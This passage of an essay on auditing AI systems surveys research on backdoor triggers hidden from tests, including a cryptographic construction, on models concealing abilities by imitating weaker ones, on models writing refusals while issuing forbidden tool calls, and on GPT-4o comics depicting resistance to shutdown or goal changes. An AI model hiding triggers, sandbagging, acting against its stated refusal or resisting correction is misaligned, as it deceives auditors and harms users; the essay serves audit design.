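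All of this assumes that the tests are roughly independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request may be worth far fewer than 300 tests, since an assistant that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. The limit also applies to the risk per test, which adds up over many tasks. An assistant that leaks in 1% of tasks has a 63% chance of at least one leak in 100 independent tasks. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a clean record limits an agent's risk over a long sequence of steps only if the auditors also have a model of the losses from failures. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that the limit doesn't carry over to later operation if the behaviour can change after the audit.

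### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses a model with a hidden internal switch, as in a backdoor. Inputs called triggers turn the switch on and make the model behave unsafely. On every other input, its outputs are identical to those of a safe model. Triggers make up a small share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. This difference can arise unintentionally. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and somebody then drives it only in a snowy region.

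The number of queries needed to find the switch comes from the sampling calculation, with ε in place of p. At ε = 0.1%, it takes 1,000 random queries on average to hit a trigger, 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. (The exact formula gives 2,995 for 95%, because the proof uses an approximation.) So random testing finds a hidden switch as easily as any other behaviour that appears in one test in a thousand. The switch is more dangerous, though, because it may be on far more often in real use than in the tests.

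Srivastava calculates a minimum error for an auditor who draws m test inputs at random and then estimates the average harm in real use. For at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, the estimate will be off on average by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Here L is the difference in expected harm between a trigger and an ordinary input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and (1 − ε)ᵐ is again the chance that every test misses. If triggers make up 0.1% of tests (ε) and 20% of real use (δ), and every trigger causes the maximum harm, the error after 300 tests is at least 3.7 percentage points. The bound is cautious, since someone with no evidence who had to guess whether the risk was 0% or 20% would be off by ten points on average over the two cases.

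If the assistant leaks files only through email, and the auditors never see its email, no test can reveal the switch, so ε = 0. Then (1 − ε)ᵐ stays at 1 and the minimum error stays at δL/4, or five points in the example, however many written tests the auditors add. This applies the bound to a case that Srivastava does not discuss. An omitted channel therefore differs from a small sample, which auditors can fix by running more tests.

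Human auditors usually follow up on suspicious replies rather than draw prompts at random. Srivastava has a separate result for auditors who adapt in this way, but it is weaker than it may look because the proof uses a random hash function to scatter the triggers over all possible inputs. Every new query then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the earlier replies were, and the chance of a hit in m queries is at most mε. For 300 queries that is 30%, close to the 26% for random sampling, so adapting to replies hardly helps when the triggers are scattered this way.

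But scattering the triggers evenly also makes them as rare in real use as in the tests, so the error bound for adaptive auditors, (εL/4)(1 − mε), contains ε and not δ. In the example, this bound is less than 0.02 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't show that an adaptive auditor would miss a danger that is common in real use. Real triggers probably have some structure, such as a topic, a date or a particular customer, and Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive questioning does better against specific kinds of model.

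Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a switch that is often triggered in normal use but stays hidden from clever questioning. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. For example, every request to the office assistant could carry two long codes, and the switch would turn on only when the codes match under such a function. The company's live system holds the key and attaches matching codes to every customer's request. Auditors who have neither the key nor any way to compute the function would practically never produce a match, even with millions of queries.

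If the auditors could compute the function, they could pick one code, work out the other and turn the switch on at once. The result also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the auditors reaching the model by a different route from the customers. Auditors who could watch real requests on the live system would see the unsafe behaviour immediately, without looking inside the model.

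Srivastava presents white-box access as a way around these limits. The auditor uses a probe, a tool that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the switch is on. If the probe is right 75% of the time in both states, the theorem guarantees an estimate of real-use risk within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 39,500 test inputs and as many inputs from real use. The comparison with the other theorems is not quite fair, however, because their black-box auditors have no inputs from real use. If they had some, they could run the model on about 185 of them and average the harm they saw. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's proof also uses, guarantees the same precision for this method. Realistic inputs therefore seem to matter more in this theorem than access to the model's internals.

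The bounds are for worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models have such switches. Most of the results also assume that the unsafe model shows no sign of being unsafe on ordinary inputs. A real assistant that leaks files by email might leave some trace in its written answers that auditors could find.

### What several channels can tell apart

Leaving out the emails does no harm if the written answers would reveal everything the emails do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) provides a way to make this precise. This theoretical preprint presents proofs and reinterprets published experiments, but reports no new ones. Its basic idea is that every observer sorts the situations it might face into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition.

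Mahran's worked example is a set of twenty solutions to maths problems, one for each combination of final answer (0 to 9) and reasoning (valid or flawed). A judge who reads only the final answer sorts the solutions into ten groups of two. An observer who reads only the reasoning sorts them into two groups of ten. Together they can tell all twenty apart, because any two solutions differ in their answer, their reasoning or both. Mahran calls this combined sorting the join. Several channels combine in the same way, and together they distinguish any two solutions that at least one of them distinguishes.

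The model under test, like its evaluator, can respond differently to two inputs only if it can tell them apart. If it draws finer distinctions than the evaluator does, it can ignore them and answer as a model without them would. But a model that can't tell two inputs apart has to give both the same reply, and it fails on at least one if no reply is right for both. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates.

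Mahran demonstrates this with an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. No test the evaluator can grade reveals more about the distinctions a model can draw. Suppose the judge who reads only final answers gives this test to two models. One honestly misreads every 8 as a 3, and it fails. The other can read the reasoning but conceals this, and it passes on all twenty solutions. An auditor who treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the honest model and clear the one that was hiding its ability.

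Adding the observer who reads the reasoning helps only partly. The concealing model now fails on every flawed solution, but a model that really can't read the reasoning gives identical replies. The wider audit has found a weakness in the model's replies, but the auditors still don't know whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

The general result is that a model which draws every distinction a weaker model draws can imitate the weaker model exactly, and then no evaluator who relies on behaviour can tell the two apart, however many channels or tests the evaluator uses. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating. The proof is simple, and I see no way around it for exact imitation. In practice, imitation may be inexact, as with models that researchers have trained to approximate a weaker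 one, and then the audit's scope matters again. For example, an assistant might write clumsy invoices when asked in conversation and good ones when it fills in a payment form through a tool. Only auditors who see both channels could notice the mismatch. This would show that the assistant differs from the weaker model, but the auditors would need some idea of how honest models behave before they could call the difference concealment.

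### Removing a channel

Under Mahran's join criterion, a new observer increases what a group can tell apart exactly when it separates at least one pair of situations that the existing observers do not. If we treat the channels that remain in an audit as the existing group, it follows directly that removing a channel loses information exactly when that channel separated situations that the remaining channels do not. Mahran does not state the result in this form.

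The table shows four things the office assistant might do when a user asks it to check the figures in a confidential report and email the report to a client. The assistant controls the answer channel because it writes the answer, but it can't alter the log, which the company's mail server writes.

| What the assistant does | Written answer, if honest | Mail server's log |
|---|---|---|
| A. Checks the figures and emails the client | Figures checked | Client |
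| B. Skips the check and emails the client | Figures not checked | Client |
| C. Checks the figures and emails the client and an outsider | Figures checked | Client and outsider |
| D. Skips the check and emails the client and an outsider | Figures not checked | Client and outsider |

Auditors can distinguish A from B only by an honest written answer, and A from C only by the log, so leaving out either channel loses information. If they leave out the log, the assistant can hide the leak without lying, because its written answer is the same whether or not it copied in an outsider.

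If the written answer also lists the recipients, an honest answer would let the auditors tell all four situations apart, and by the join criterion they could drop the log without losing any information. But this depends on the answer being honest, and the assistant might lie.

Mahran deals with lying in another theorem, the redundancy bound. It assumes that the model can make one channel show any reading while the others show the truth, and that the auditors accept a set of readings only if some situation could have produced all of them. The model can then pass one situation off as another exactly when the two situations produce different readings on the channel it controls and the same readings on every other channel.

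In the table, an assistant that skipped the check and emailed only the client (B) can write "Figures checked" and pass for one that did the check (A), because the log is the same in both cases. An assistant that emailed an outsider (C) can't pass for A while the auditors have the log. If its answer lists only the client as a recipient, the answer contradicts the log, and the auditors know that something is wrong. Without the log, they have nothing to compare the answer with, so the assistant can pass off any of the four situations as any other.

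If the model is dishonest, a channel that otherwise seems redundant may be the only protection. Auditors who don't trust the model should compare the channel they plan to drop only with the remaining channels that the model can't control. In the example no such channel remains, so dropping the log is a serious loss even if the written answer is supposed to contain the same information.

The criterion shows only whether a channel is informative. A channel that separates one trivial pair meets it, and so does one that reveals a leak in a fifth of all tasks. Auditors still need to estimate how often a behaviour appears in each channel before they can decide how to divide a fixed number of tests among the channels.

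### How well the assumptions hold

The theory requires that the same input always gets the same reply. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Mahran counts the random seed, the number that fixes those choices, as part of the input. If auditors can't hold the seed fixed, a model that can't tell two inputs apart may still pass the echo test on both by luck, with a probability of at most 1/4. If the auditors repeat both tests m times, the chance that the model passes every time is at most 4⁻ᵐ, or about 0.1% for five repetitions. Memory is a harder problem than randomness, because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations can respond differently to the same request later. Mahran's theory excludes such systems.

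When outputs are noisy, a channel may also add information even if it draws no new distinctions. Two unreliable graders who look for the same fault may do better together than either alone, because their errors partly cancel out. The join criterion does not account for this averaging.

Auditors usually can't test every input. A model that confuses two inputs is certain to fail only if the auditors test both of them. Testing everything is easy with twenty maths solutions, but a form with twenty yes-or-no boxes has more than a million possible combinations. Mahran does not calculate how many tests it would take to find a confused pair, so auditors who sample at random still have to use the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Neither the imitation result nor the join criterion depends on exhaustive testing, and more tests can't distinguish two models that always behave identically.

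How auditors organise their work determines whether anyone checks the channels against each other. If one team grades the written answers and another reviews the mail log, the first may read that only the client received the report while the second sees an email to an address it has no reason to question, and both could approve what they saw. The log must also be outside the model's control. An assistant with administrator rights on the mail server might be able to edit the log, which would leave the auditors with no independent channel. Adding the model's reasoning trace would not restore the check, since the model writes that too, although Mahran notes that a model that falsifies its reasoning may disturb its answer in the process.

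Information from a channel within the audit's scope can still be lost if the person or program grading the outputs doesn't distinguish the situations that matter. For example, an automatic grader that records only whether the assistant sent an email would group A and C together, even if the full log was available. Running more tests with that grader would not help, but a grader that also reads the list of recipients would distinguish A from C.

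The widest gap is between telling inputs apart and being able to perform a task. Mahran proves that a model can't do a task if it confuses inputs that need different responses, but a model that tells those inputs apart may still be unable to do the task. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes all inputs and passes the echo test, but can't do anything else. Similarly, an assistant that reliably tells convincing invoices from clumsy ones may still be unable to forge one. There is a similar gap for concealment, because the theory shows that some set of replies would perfectly imitate a weaker model, but it doesn't show that the stronger model could work out those replies. To do so, the stronger model would have to know in detail how the weaker one behaves, including which mistakes it makes. Experiments are needed to find out how well actual models can do this.

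## Written answers compared with tool calls

A single turn can contain both text and tool calls, and nothing ensures that the two agree unless somebody has added a check. For example, if a user asks the office assistant to send a confidential salary file to an outside address, the assistant might reply that it can't share confidential files and also issue a command that emails the file.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) describe asking Google's Gemma 3 27B for a patient's full record without an access request. The model wrote that it could not do this, cited privacy rules and asked for the patient's ID. The log for the same turn contains a command to retrieve a patient's record, including protected health information, using an ID the model had made up. An auditor who read only the reply would record a correct refusal.

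### Refusals and calls in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, defined a measure of this divergence. A run counts as a GAP case if the model attempts at least one forbidden tool call, but its final reply refuses the request and contains none of the personal data that the researchers planted. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with mock tools in six fields such as law, finance and pharmaceuticals. Most of the harmful requests used manipulation, such as a false claim of authority. The models' standing instructions came in three versions: neutral, with a safety reminder, and with encouragement to use tools. The tests produced 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with harmful requests. The researchers used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls, so the result did not depend on an AI judge.

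GPT-5.2 had the highest GAP rate, at 21% of harmful runs under neutral instructions and 28% when the instructions encouraged tool use. The other five models stayed below 10% throughout. With the safety reminder, the six models still produced 219 cases, about 5% of the harmful runs in that condition. Nearly half of these were legal scenarios, in which confidentiality often led the model to refuse in writing but did not stop it from making the tool call.

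A low GAP rate can be misleading, because a model that never refuses in writing can't have GAP cases. GLM-4.7 had a GAP rate of 7% under neutral instructions, but in 57% of runs it made a forbidden call and then put personal data in its reply.

Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call. But those instructions were to call the relevant tools before responding, so a model that followed them, looked at the data and then declined to pass it on would count as a GAP case. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they can't always distinguish this pattern from a refusal that the model failed to act on. They reply that the query is itself the violation, since a real database would receive it immediately. This argument is strong for emails and payments, which are hard to undo, but weaker for a lookup whose results the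 model doesn't pass on. The 219 cases with the safety reminder are better evidence, because the models in those cases were instructed to check authorisation before calling any tool.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, looked for refusals in the same turn as the tool call, when the model had presumably not yet seen the result. They gave seven small open-weight models a single tool that fetches web pages. Each of 296 harmful requests gave the address of a relevant web page and asked the model to use the page for the harmful task. The models called the tool on 8–90% of these requests, and on 95–100% of requests to summarise the same pages.

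The models wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their tool calls for harmful requests (95% interval 31.1 to 36.2). The rate ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 such calls, to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Calls in turns without text count as having no refusal, so the rate among turns with text would be higher.

Fetching a web page is usually harmless, and a model might have a good reason to look at a page before refusing. The answers that the models gave after such a call are more worrying. An AI judge rated 74.5% of them harmful on average, and 86.8% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The judge agreed with a human annotator in 86% of a sample. If Mistral-Nemo-12B's harmful-answer rate and its 46.6% refusal rate cover the same calls, as they appear to, then in at least a third of those calls the model wrote a refusal, fetched the page anyway and then gave a harmful answer.

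### Refusals in chat and calls in a separate run

An audit can also miss the problem by testing the model without its tools. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. Each group contained versions of one request as ordinary chat, with tools attached, and with tools plus pressure or manipulative framing. Each of five open models received 384 groups of harmful requests. For the requests that a model refused in chat, the researchers calculated how often it made an unsafe call on the matching request with tools. They recorded the calls without executing them.

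With ordinary tool prompts, the rate of unsafe tool calls on requests that the model had refused in chat ranged from 10% for Command R7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Under pressure, the range was 10% to 66%, so most of the gap between written answers and tool calls existed without added pressure. Chat refusal rates were poor predictors of which models would act safely. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Command R7B refused 67%, but Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe calls on refused requests was about five times as high. Command R7B's low rate is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

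The chat and tool versions in this study also differed in wording, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the change from chat to tools into steps. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public set of tests for AI agents, and kept the task description the same throughout. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from chat to an explicit instruction to use tools. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from 94.1% to 9.6%.

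Telling the model that it was an autonomous assistant, without giving it any tools, made little difference to refusals. Refusals fell substantially once the tools became visible, even though the prompt still asked for an answer in prose. Making the tools visible accounted for 35–88% of the total drop, depending on the model. The standing instructions also told the model to issue tool calls, which conflicted with the request for prose. When the researchers removed the instruction to issue tool calls, visible tools still accounted for 23–62% of the drop.

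The size of the drop is less certain than its direction because the researchers measured refusal differently in the two settings. An AI judge assessed the chat replies, while in the tool conditions the researchers checked whether the model had called the required function. AgentHarm's tasks also ask for actions that a model can't perform in chat. Llama-3.1-8B declined about 39% of the benign tasks in chat, sometimes because it lacked the tools, and it may have refused some harmful tasks for the same reason.

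### What each percentage is a share of

The headline figures have different denominators and can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Figure | Share of what | Where the refusal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | 28% (GPT-5.2, tool use encouraged) | All harmful runs in that condition | Final reply of the same run |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | 79.3% (same model and condition) | Runs that ended in a written refusal without personal data | Final reply of the same run |
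| Gupta and colleagues | 10–52%, up to 66% under pressure | Harmful requests that the model refused in chat | A separate chat run |
| Nawal and colleagues | 33.6% (seven models pooled) | Tool calls made for harmful requests | The turn that contains the call |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | 15.5–84.4 points | None: a difference between two refusal rates | Separate chat and tool runs |

Changing the denominator can affect the result more than changing the model. When its instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in about 84% of harmful runs, and in 28% of harmful runs it both attempted one and refused in writing. So 79% of its refusals came with a forbidden call, but only about 33% of its runs with a forbidden call included a refusal. The 33% figure is close to the 33.6% that Nawal and colleagues found, although their models and tool were quite different.

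### Proposed internal causes

Safety training has mostly rewarded and penalised text. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore suggest that models write replies and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that training shaped the process for replies more. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis and say their data can't confirm it.

The results also show that the separation between written answers and tool calls is incomplete. With the safety reminder, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call in 73% of harmful runs, up from 31% without it. The reminder clearly affected the model's actions, but mainly by making it use tools less. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%.

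Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern inside open models. They averaged each model's internal activity just before it began to reply, once over harmful requests and once over benign ones. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and they treat a new prompt's position along it as the strength of the refusal signal. The signal was weaker with tools attached in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

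If the weaker signal were the whole cause, restoring it should prevent most unsafe calls. The researchers set it to its value in the matching chat run, and in four models only 13–34% of the unsafe calls disappeared. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no tool call on that request rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. Raising the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, but it also removed 87–90% of the calls on benign requests.

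Rodríguez and colleagues offer a different account. In their experiments, the information that a request was harmful was still present when tools were involved. A direction calculated from chat prompts could separate harmful from benign tool prompts, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91. But when a request registered as equally harmful in both settings, a refusal was less likely with tools, especially for milder requests, as if the tool setting raised the threshold for refusing.

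They also found that the shift along the harm direction was not unusually large compared with shifts along random directions. This makes the weaker signal in Gupta and colleagues' study harder to interpret, because their refusal direction is also a difference between harmful and benign requests. Part of the weakening may therefore be a general effect of adding tools to the prompt. However, the two studies used mostly different models, and a general shift would not explain why a weaker signal predicts unsafe tool calls.

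Nawal and colleagues tested more directly whether written refusal and tool use are connected. They strengthened the internal direction associated with written refusals and counted tool calls. Compared with a random push of the same size, the change in the rate of tool calls ranged from a fall of 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B to a rise of 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the seven models showed no clear effect, but one would have been hard to detect in those models because of the random push or a very low rate of tool calls.

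They then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved tools. In three models, tool calls on new harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still called the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests. Two other models stopped using the tool even for benign requests, and Qwen2.5-7B called it on 99% of harmful ones. With one training run per model, this is only pilot evidence, but it shows that training on text can change actions, though not reliably.

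None of this establishes where the gap comes from. Rodríguez and colleagues say it could arise in pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or some combination.

### Failed transfer or concealment

These studies suggest that safety behaviour learned for written answers does not fully carry over to tool calls. A model may recognise a request as harmful, write that it won't help, and then help through a tool call. This can look like lying, but the studies don't show that any of the models was hiding an ability or trying to deceive anyone.

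The models also used the tools for benign requests, and their forbidden calls appeared in the logs, so they were not concealing a capability in the ordinary sense. Hidden behaviour, which a model doesn't admit to when asked, is harder to rule out because the studies measured refusals and calls, not what the models would say about their calls afterwards. Internal evidence doesn't rule it in or out either, because researchers can read from a model's activity that a request is harmful, but this doesn't mean the model is using that information to plan a deception.

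Some details fit failed transfer better. Cartagena and Teixeira mention preliminary observations of the opposite mismatch, in which models reported completing tasks that a safeguard had blocked. A model trying to hide forbidden actions would have no reason to claim ones that never happened. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to manipulate it and that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to use the tools anyway and let the access controls determine what was allowed. It requested four production secrets, and the safeguard blocked the requests. Taken at face value, the model's reasoning openly showed poor judgement about who is responsible for security.

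To show concealment, researchers would need evidence that the mismatch depends on what the model expects others to see. They could tell a model in some runs that reviewers read only its replies, and in others that they also read its tool calls. If the model made more forbidden calls when it believed nobody would see them, that would suggest concealment. The test would need a control, because any mention of reviewers may act as a safety reminder. Cartagena and Teixeira found no significant difference between monitored and unmonitored runs, but the models had no way of knowing about the monitoring, so this comparison can't show whether they were concealing anything.

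Researchers could also ask the model what it had just done while the record of its tool calls was still in its context. A model that was merely confused should make mistakes about both permitted and forbidden calls, so repeated denials of only the forbidden ones would be much more suspicious. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers found an internal signal for being observed and altering it changed how often the model's answers failed to match its calls, or if training records showed that somebody had rewarded the model for misleading reviewers.

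Until auditors have evidence of this kind, they shouldn't treat a mismatch between text and action as a sign of a hidden agenda. In these studies, models with no known planted secret regularly produced mismatches, and some did so very often, so an auditor who reported each one as concealment would probably raise many false alarms.

### What follows for the scope of an audit

When a deployed system can act, reading its written refusals is a poor substitute for testing its actions. Auditors of the office assistant should test it with its email tools attached and record every call it attempts, including those a safeguard blocks. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls. Their test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points.

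Testing with tools attached and reading the log are separate requirements. If auditors test the assistant as a plain chatbot, they may see refusals that disappear once it has tools. If they attach the tools but read only the replies, they will catch an assistant that openly says it is complying but miss one that writes a refusal and carries out the request anyway. In terms of the join criterion, auditors can't separate a refusal that the model kept to from one that it didn't by reading the reply alone, but they can with the log.

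The test should also use the standing instructions the assistant will have when deployed. The share of GPT-5.2's harmful runs that contained no forbidden tool call varied from 16% to 73% depending on the instructions, so a result under one set of instructions is weak evidence about another.

None of this requires access to the model's weights. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their whole experiment through the developers' and resellers' ordinary interfaces, for about $120 in fees. Mock tools like theirs make it safe to see what a model would attempt, but they return data without requiring a login or permission, so behaviour in a real system may differ. Cartagena and Teixeira also applied their rules to each call separately, so the rules would miss a harmful sequence of individually harmless calls.

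Auditors who add the tool log still need to read the written answers. In Nawal and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B looked the safest of the seven models by its actions because it called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests. But when it made no call, 64.5% of its written answers were harmful.

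## Images, speech and reasoning traces

The office assistant in the running example also draws charts and pictures. If safety training covers pictures even less than it covers tool calls, its pictures may show tendencies that its written answers don't, and auditors who read only text would miss those tendencies.

### Comics about shutdown and changed goals

In *Show, not tell* (2025), Tan and a safety researcher who posts as eggsyntax compared what GPT-4o wrote with what it drew. GPT-4o was an OpenAI model that could generate images itself instead of sending a description to a separate image program. The researchers asked about the model's own future, such as what would happen if OpenAI shut it down or changed its goals. They judged whether the comics it drew expressed something that the written versions did not, such as sadness or resistance, and concluded that GPT-4o was more opinionated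 in images than in text.

Scoring a comic takes judgement. eggsyntax says they counted some borderline comics as showing no difference, so the result if anything understates the gap. In a later forum exchange, eggsyntax and another user disagreed about four comics that GPT-4o produced after the user told it that one of its old goals was wrong. The user thought the robot agreed to the change in two comics, said "Wait" in one, and intervened in the last on learning that its new goal was to eradicate mankind. eggsyntax read three of the four as resistance, and added that the comics are hard to interpret because GPT-4o gets confused about who is talking. With so few comics, reading one differently changes the rate of resistance from 50% to 75%.

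It's also unclear how worrying the resistance is, since most people would want a robot to refuse to eradicate mankind. eggsyntax replies that developers will mainly want to change a model's values when those values are bad, so a general tendency to resist is a problem even if the values in the experiment are good.

The most dramatic interpretation is that the comics reveal what the model "really" believes, and that training suppressed this in its text. Somebody in the discussion cited an OpenAI employee as saying that the company did little or no reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of the outputs) on image generation, which would fit this interpretation. Even so, eggsyntax thinks it is premature. The model may adopt a somewhat different persona when it draws, which need not be more genuine than the one it writes in. The text and image processes may also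 share most of the model's internal components, in which case training on text would have shaped the pictures indirectly.

Another forum user, CBiddulph, suggested a more mundane explanation: comics in the training data tend to contain drama and surprise. A comic in which engineers switch off a robot and the robot doesn't mind would have little of either. eggsyntax proposed testing this with neutral subjects, such as what would happen if someone picked up a toad, and ran a quick test. Two of the results seemed to support CBiddulph's explanation and one was perhaps evidence against it. CBiddulph also tried diagrams, which are less likely to share the comics' bias towards drama, and eggsyntax became less certain of what was going on.

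I find the drama explanation the hardest to dismiss. A good test would be to ask the model for comics about other characters, such as an accountant who learns that her firm is changing her job. If the accountant resists as often as the robot does, the resistance is evidence about the conventions of comics rather than about the model. Scorers should also not know which prompt produced which picture.

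The comics are direct evidence of what the assistant will show users, and their cause matters less for that question. But a drawing of a robot resisting shutdown is very weak evidence that the assistant would do the same. Auditors would learn more about that by giving the assistant tools and staging a shutdown.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, partly because later OpenAI models produce pictures differently. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini (a safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI (2025) says that these models can't generate images natively but can call an image-generation tool, as GPT-6 Astra does. In such a system, the language model writes a request for a comic and the image model draws it. Auditors who can see the request can tell which model a detail came from. For example, a robot's defiance came from the language model if the request specified it,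 and from the image model if the request was only for "a comic about a shutdown".

The choice of language model also affects which pictures users get. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini on requests designed to produce forbidden images, with the same safeguards around the image tool. All three scored between 96% and 98% on avoiding unsafe pictures. But o3 turned down 45% of the requests it should have accepted, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. An audit of the image tool alone would have missed this difference.

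Text and pictures can also differ on more ordinary subjects, such as politics. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) reports that ChatGPT showed political leanings in both, and that their degree and direction depended on the theme. ChatGPT also repeatedly refused to generate content representing certain mainstream perspectives. Auditors therefore can't assume that political bias measured in text on a few themes will be the same in images or on other themes, and they have to decide in advance how to count refusals.

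### The same question in a different format

While the comics experiment changed the form of the output, a larger body of work changes the form of the input to test whether the model still gives the same answer. This work is about how the format of a question affects the ability that a test measures, not about hidden behaviour in images.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, built two sets of tests called REST and REST+. In REST, each question appears as text, as a picture of the text, and in a mixed form with part of the question in each. A model that can't read the picture would fail for an uninteresting reason, so the researchers first had it transcribe the picture, and their main results cover only the questions that it transcribed perfectly. The consistency score is the share of those questions to which the model gave the same answer in all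 three forms.

None of the 15 models was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 90.7% and 90.3%, and the small model DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did worst, at 6.6%. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it could answer in another form.

The questions came from three existing test sets and a new one, in which the model solves simple systems of equations. The new set is useful because the models can't have seen it in training. The table shows results on the new set for four of the models.

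| Model | Correct as text | Correct as picture | Same answer in all three forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7% | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 87.2% | 75.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 62.0% | 39.3% |
| InternVL3 (2B) | 14.0% | 33.3% | 4.7% |

GPT-4o-mini answered only 39.3% of the questions the same way in all three forms, although its average scores with text and pictures were about the same. An auditor who compared only those two averages might conclude that the format made little difference and miss the inconsistency.

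Most models did better with text. One exception was InternVL3 (2B), which solved more than twice as many of the equations from pictures as from text, so a text-only test would have badly underestimated it. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 76.5% of a set of school-level maths problems from text but 54.5% from pictures. It solved 85.9% of them in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three.

REST+ also varies the font, colour and resolution of the picture. GPT-5-mini's consistency fell to 67.6%, and the best model, InternVL3 (14B), reached only 72.1%. Consistency probably fell partly because more versions of each question have to agree, but resolution clearly mattered too. At the lowest resolution, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.3% at the highest, although the researchers had checked that people could read the text. Font made little difference,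 and most models did slightly better with coloured text than with black.

The lowest scores in REST partly reflect weak models, since a model that guesses will often contradict itself in any format. To tell how much of the remaining inconsistency comes from the format, we would also need to know how often a model changes its answer when the question is only reworded in text. Neither point seems likely to explain the whole gap for the stronger models, but the effect of format may be smaller than the scores suggest.

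An auditor testing for a dangerous ability wants to know the most the model can do, so the best result across formats is more relevant than the result in any one of them. If the office assistant can't forge an invoice from a written description, the auditors should also try a scanned example. A success there would show that the assistant had the ability but the written test hadn't elicited it. This wouldn't mean the assistant had been hiding the ability, since nothing in REST suggests that the models failed on purpose.

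### Sound, speech and other languages

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, extended the comparison to sound. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5, three "omni" models that process text, images and audio in one system. They asked each multiple-choice question once with an audio clip and once with an equivalent image, keeping the four answers the same.

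On 1,350 questions from one family of tasks, the models chose different answers for the audio and the image 23% to 61% of the time. On 465 questions about spatial relations, they did so 54% to 70% of the time. Two independent random guesses among four options would differ 75% of the time, so the models may often have been guessing on the spatial questions in at least one format. The figures are therefore poor evidence that a model understood the sound and then answered differently.

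The researchers could also predict from the models' internal activity whether the two answers would differ, with an accuracy of about 66% to 73% (50% is chance). The prediction needs the activity from both versions of the question, so it can't serve as an early warning. Altering the activity along the directions that predicted disagreement hardly changed the answers, and random alterations had about the same effect. Altering the part that encoded the chosen answer changed at least 83% of answers at the largest strength. Auditors with white-box access therefore can't assume that a signal that predicts a mismatch also causes it.

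The models in this experiment received audio but answered with a letter from A to D, so the results don't bear on spoken output. If the office assistant writes a reply and a separate program reads it out, auditors can get the words from the text, and the audio adds only things like tone and mispronunciation. If the model generates speech directly, auditors can't assume that a refusal it learned in writing will carry over to speech, and the failed transfer from text to tool calls is a reason to check.

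The same matched design would work for languages. Auditors could put each question to the assistant in English and in another language, such as Welsh, and compare the answers and refusals. Following REST, they should first confirm that the model understood the question, perhaps by having it translate the Welsh back into English. Otherwise, they might mistake poor Welsh for a refusal or a missing ability. As with any untested channel, a clean audit in English gives no upper bound on how often the assistant misbehaves in Welsh.

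### What a reasoning trace adds

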